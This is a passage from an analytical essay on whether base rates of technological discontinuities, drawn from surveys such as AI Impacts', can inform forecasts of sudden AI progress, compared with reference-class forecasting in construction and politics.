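Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when many predictions are made at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, if a hospital has two models that disagree about thousands of patients, it can wait for the outcomes and see which model was further off in the cases where they disagreed. A forecast of whether AI progress will jump is much closer to the individual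 case. Researchers could check thousands of small forecasts about benchmarks in this way, but large discontinuities are too rare for such a check.

### Where reference classes work well

Planners of large building projects have used reference classes successfully for about twenty years. The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who noticed that people planning a project think about its particular steps and neglect how similar projects turned out. To correct for this, a planner finds a class of similar finished projects, measures how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match.

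*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, examined 258 transport projects and found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. In 2004, consultants used such figures to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. Judging by past rail projects, the line needed a budget of £400 million, 57 percent above the base cost, to have an 80 percent chance of staying within it. The promoters had allowed for £320 million.

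Even here, the choice of reference class affected the size of the correction, though not its direction. If the consultants had classed the tram with roads, where the corresponding addition was 32 percent, they would have estimated about £337 million. Both classes gave a higher figure than the promoters'.

Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method in 2016 on data from real projects. It forecast both cost and duration more accurately than the common alternatives they tried, which included computer simulation of the project's steps. But Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have argued that Flyvbjerg's figures for overruns are so large partly because he measures from the early estimate used to decide whether to build. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract.

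World politics is a closer comparison because its classes are less clearly defined. In a series of forecasting tournaments, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) gave some participants a short training course that included looking for comparable past cases. The trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than the untrained ones. The course also taught other techniques, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes, but the result suggests that a method of this kind can help even without an official list of similar cases.

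Technological discontinuities are harder in several ways. Every finished railway has a cost overrun or underrun, so 58 railways give 58 useful results, whereas most technology trends show only that no discontinuity occurred. Planners also classify a project as a railway before anyone knows what it will cost, and all its costs are in the same unit. Most importantly, planners are known to be too optimistic, so they have a specific error to correct, but nobody has shown that technology forecasters generally expect too many or too few discontinuities.

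One view is that even a rough rate of discontinuities is a useful check on intuition. Another is that the choice of reference class already determines the conclusion, so the rate adds nothing. A third is that the rate is weak evidence, to be averaged over several reference classes and easily overridden by knowledge of how a technology works. To judge between these views, it helps to ask whether two teams working separately would get similar rates, and whether the rate would have improved forecasts made at the time.

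### A rough rate as a check on intuition

AI Impacts used its low rate both as a starting point and as a premise in its replies to particular arguments that AI progress will jump. One such argument is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, so the first machine to do so will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large discontinuities are rare, replacement must rarely cause them.

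The logic is sound, but its strength depends on the rate:

chance that the mechanism brings a jump ≤ share of technologies that jump ÷ share that have the mechanism

Suppose half of all technologies go through a replacement of this kind. If 5 percent of technologies jump, replacement leads to a jump at most 10 percent of the time. If 32 percent jump, the limit is 64 percent, which makes the reply much weaker.

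AI Impacts published the page in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, a month after Grace's summary of the survey. By then the survey had found 88 discontinuities above the same ten-year threshold, but the page still described the rate as extremely low and the investigation as unfinished. A footnote listed the cases documented so far as nuclear weapons, superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes".

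Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on this 2018 page for the low base rate and cites the survey for the existence of century-sized jumps. It makes the narrower claim that large jumps are rare in "highly optimized domains". When thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions are alternatives, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. With 100 equal and independent contributions, relative fluctuations would be a tenth as large as with one.

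DeepMind describes the survey as a search among metrics that people were optimising. That is only partly true, since most of the trends with large discontinuities were product features. The best evidence for DeepMind's claim is that none of the survey's six trends in product performance, or its three that also account for cost, had a large discontinuity. This is weak support, because a true rate of 28 percent would still produce nine trends without a large discontinuity about 5 percent of the time, and the three that account for cost were especially hard to measure.

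Grace's 2020 summary for AI Impacts found discontinuities more common than she had thought. This doesn't strictly contradict DeepMind's "relatively low", because she still considered them fairly uncommon. But DeepMind's account doesn't mention that the completed survey had raised her estimate.

Work like this does change people's minds. A commenter on *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, Grace's 2018 post about the same arguments, wrote of moving "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". Judging by the next comment, the commenter was probably Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper. The post contained arguments as well as a rate, so it isn't clear which persuaded him.

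A base rate can only correct people's intuitions if they remember it accurately. One reader who returned to Grace's 2020 summary two years later was surprised at how badly they had misremembered it. They had come to believe that discontinuities almost never happen, with nuclear weapons as a possible and questionable exception, but the summary lists ten large robust events. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the error is in the direction of the older and more quotable claim.

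Two teams estimating the base rate independently would probably get different results. AI Impacts alone changed its estimate from "extremely low" to a third of trends in about two years. Both teams would probably still agree that most technologies never jump ahead by a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and that the chance of such a jump in any given year is small. That agreement is enough to correct someone who expects a breakthrough every few years.

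Whether the rate would have improved past forecasts depends on what the forecaster already believed. Suppose 1 percent of trends jump in a given decade, and a forecaster gives every trend the same probability. The table shows the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a jump and 0 otherwise.

| Forecast for every trend | Average squared error |
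|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.0180 |
| 25% | 0.0675 |

If the true rate is 1 percent, learning it would nearly halve the error of someone who had been saying 10 percent. It would barely reduce the error of someone who extrapolated every trend, although the difference between zero and 1 percent matters a great deal if a jump could be catastrophic. Someone who adopted 25 percent would do far worse than if they had used no base rate. So a rough rate is a useful check only if it is roughly right, and the available estimates differ too much to be confident that any one of them is.

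### The choice of class as the conclusion

AI Impacts' explanation of which metrics it left out could support a sceptic's case. It excluded jumps in metrics that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise sharply if a rich person took an interest. It added that if anybody had cared about the number, "the metric wouldn't have been discontinuous". If caring about a metric makes its progress smooth, then a class restricted to metrics people care about is bound to have a low rate of discontinuities.

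DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises a similar difficulty. It accepts that the historical rate may not apply after a sufficiently large paradigm shift, which could bring new problems and a different pace of progress, and would require DeepMind to rethink its whole approach anyway. It also says that a radically different training method within the current paradigm could cause a discontinuity, but describes this as unlikely. These limits are reasonable for a safety plan, but five of the survey's 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity had one because of a new paradigm. A rate that applies only without paradigm shifts therefore leaves out a large share of the jumps a forecaster might worry about.

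The best evidence that results depend on the class comes from a second opinion on Sempere's ratings. A commenter who expects gradual progress in AI went through the 12 technologies that Sempere had rated as big discontinuities:

- Printing, rockets and aluminium seemed to be jumps of a kind relevant to AI, though the commenter wanted figures for rockets and was less than certain about aluminium.
- Aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA) were cases of something going from impossible to possible.
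- Petroleum, radar, radio, cars and transistors were doubtful, or fitted gradual progress well enough.

Counting only the first group gives 3 technologies in 50, or 6 percent. Adding the second gives 14 percent, compared with Sempere's 24 percent. The commenter admitted knowing very little about most of these fields, so this isn't a careful replication. Still, the two mostly agreed about what had happened. For example, Sempere counted radar's fast wartime development as a discontinuity, while the commenter thought it was the progress that a believer in gradual progress would expect from more effort.

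Two teams that started only from the question "how often do technologies jump?" could easily estimate base rates that differ by a factor of four. Their estimates would presumably be much closer if they used the same written definitions and the same list of technologies, as they would be for two teams surveying railway costs.

But the sceptic goes too far in saying that the choice of class determined the result, because Grace chose the class herself and still found a higher rate than she expected. The survey also found large jumps in ship size and bridge spans, which people did care about, so the jumps aren't confined to metrics that nobody cares about.

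Forecasters who ignore the base rate still have to choose a reference class. An engineer who says that AI is software, and that software improves steadily, is using a reference class without counting its members. The experience of construction planners suggests that uncounted classes are often worse, since people remember the cases that suit them. Sceptics who consider base rates useless for technology need to explain why comparable cases help with forecasts about railways and, apparently, world politics. They can point to some differences between these fields, but those differences don't justify giving the base rate no weight.

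### Weak evidence that gives way to mechanism

A forecaster who thinks counting is useful but the choice of reference class is arbitrary can use several classes and treat the result as tentative. Averaging only partly helps, because the result still depends on which classes are included. The decade estimates of 0.03, 0.4, 1, 5 and 25 percent average about 6 percent, but a team that rejected the 25 percent figure would get less than 2 percent. Two teams that averaged would probably still end up closer together than two that each picked a favourite class, provided they considered similar lists.

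How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on what else the forecaster knows. The table shows the effect of evidence that is 20 or 1,000 times as likely when a jump is coming as when one isn't.

| Starting probability | After evidence of strength 20 | After evidence of strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 98% |
| 25% | 87% | 99.7% |

The base rate matters a lot when a forecaster's other evidence is only suggestive. Forecasters who start from different base rates are still far apart after seeing evidence of strength 20, but their starting points hardly matter once the evidence has strength 1,000. A physicist on the Manhattan Project in 1944 had evidence of the stronger kind. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so any bomb that worked reasonably well would be thousands of times as powerful for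 its weight as earlier explosives. The physicist needed to estimate whether the bomb would work, which the history of explosives couldn't help with.

Knowledge of a mechanism can also mislead forecasters. Before 1986, physicists widely believed that the accepted theory of superconductivity ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. A forecaster who relied only on this theory would have put the chance of a 90-kelvin superconductor near zero, lower than almost any base rate. Forecasters should therefore give a mechanism more weight in fields where theory has predicted results well. The relevant quantities for nuclear energy had been measured by 1944, whereas the limit on superconductors was an extrapolation.

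Mechanisms can also give reasons to expect smooth progress. In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. Bullet speed might jump while value for money barely changed. AI Impacts describes this argument as theoretical and its support as uncertain, though nuclear weapons are one case that seems to fit.

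The commenter who reviewed Sempere's list found 24 percent reasonable as the probability of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the probability of a jump just as AI reaches human level well below 5 percent. The commenter's reasons were that people had already worked on AI for 60 years, that nobody could name a likely cause of a jump, and that the jump would be far larger than most on the list. The commenter added that the possibility of being wrong about all this should raise the estimate.

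Restricting the 24 percent figure to one moment takes only arithmetic and needs no knowledge of AI. If the period around human level covers a tenth of the field's progress, and jumps are equally likely at any point in that progress, the figure falls to about 2.4 percent. The other reasons are judgements about mechanism, and the strength of the claim that nobody could name a cause depends on how thoroughly people looked for one.

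*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also offers more direct evidence than the survey. One study it cites predicted a language model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Another study, of broad benchmarks, found that predictions were off by up to 20 points when extrapolating to ten times the computing power. DeepMind searched for single tasks on which models had gone from guessing to over 90 percent correct in one step, and found only a few. For progress relative to computing power, results like these should count for much more than the history of bridges and pyramids. They can't rule out a jump from an untried method, and the historical rate is still one of the few pieces of evidence a forecaster has about that possibility.

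Treating the rate as weak evidence is the most defensible of the three views, but its advantage over the others is untested. A researcher could test it by cutting off historical trends at random dates, removing the trends' names, and asking two groups to forecast the next decade, telling only one of them the base rate. A third group could also have a description of the technology as experts understood it at the time. It would be difficult to find enough cases, because if about 1 percent of trends jump in a decade, the researcher would need 1,000 ten-year stretches to include around ten jumps. The survey's 38 trends would supply only 836 stretches, even if all of them ran from 1800 to 2020.
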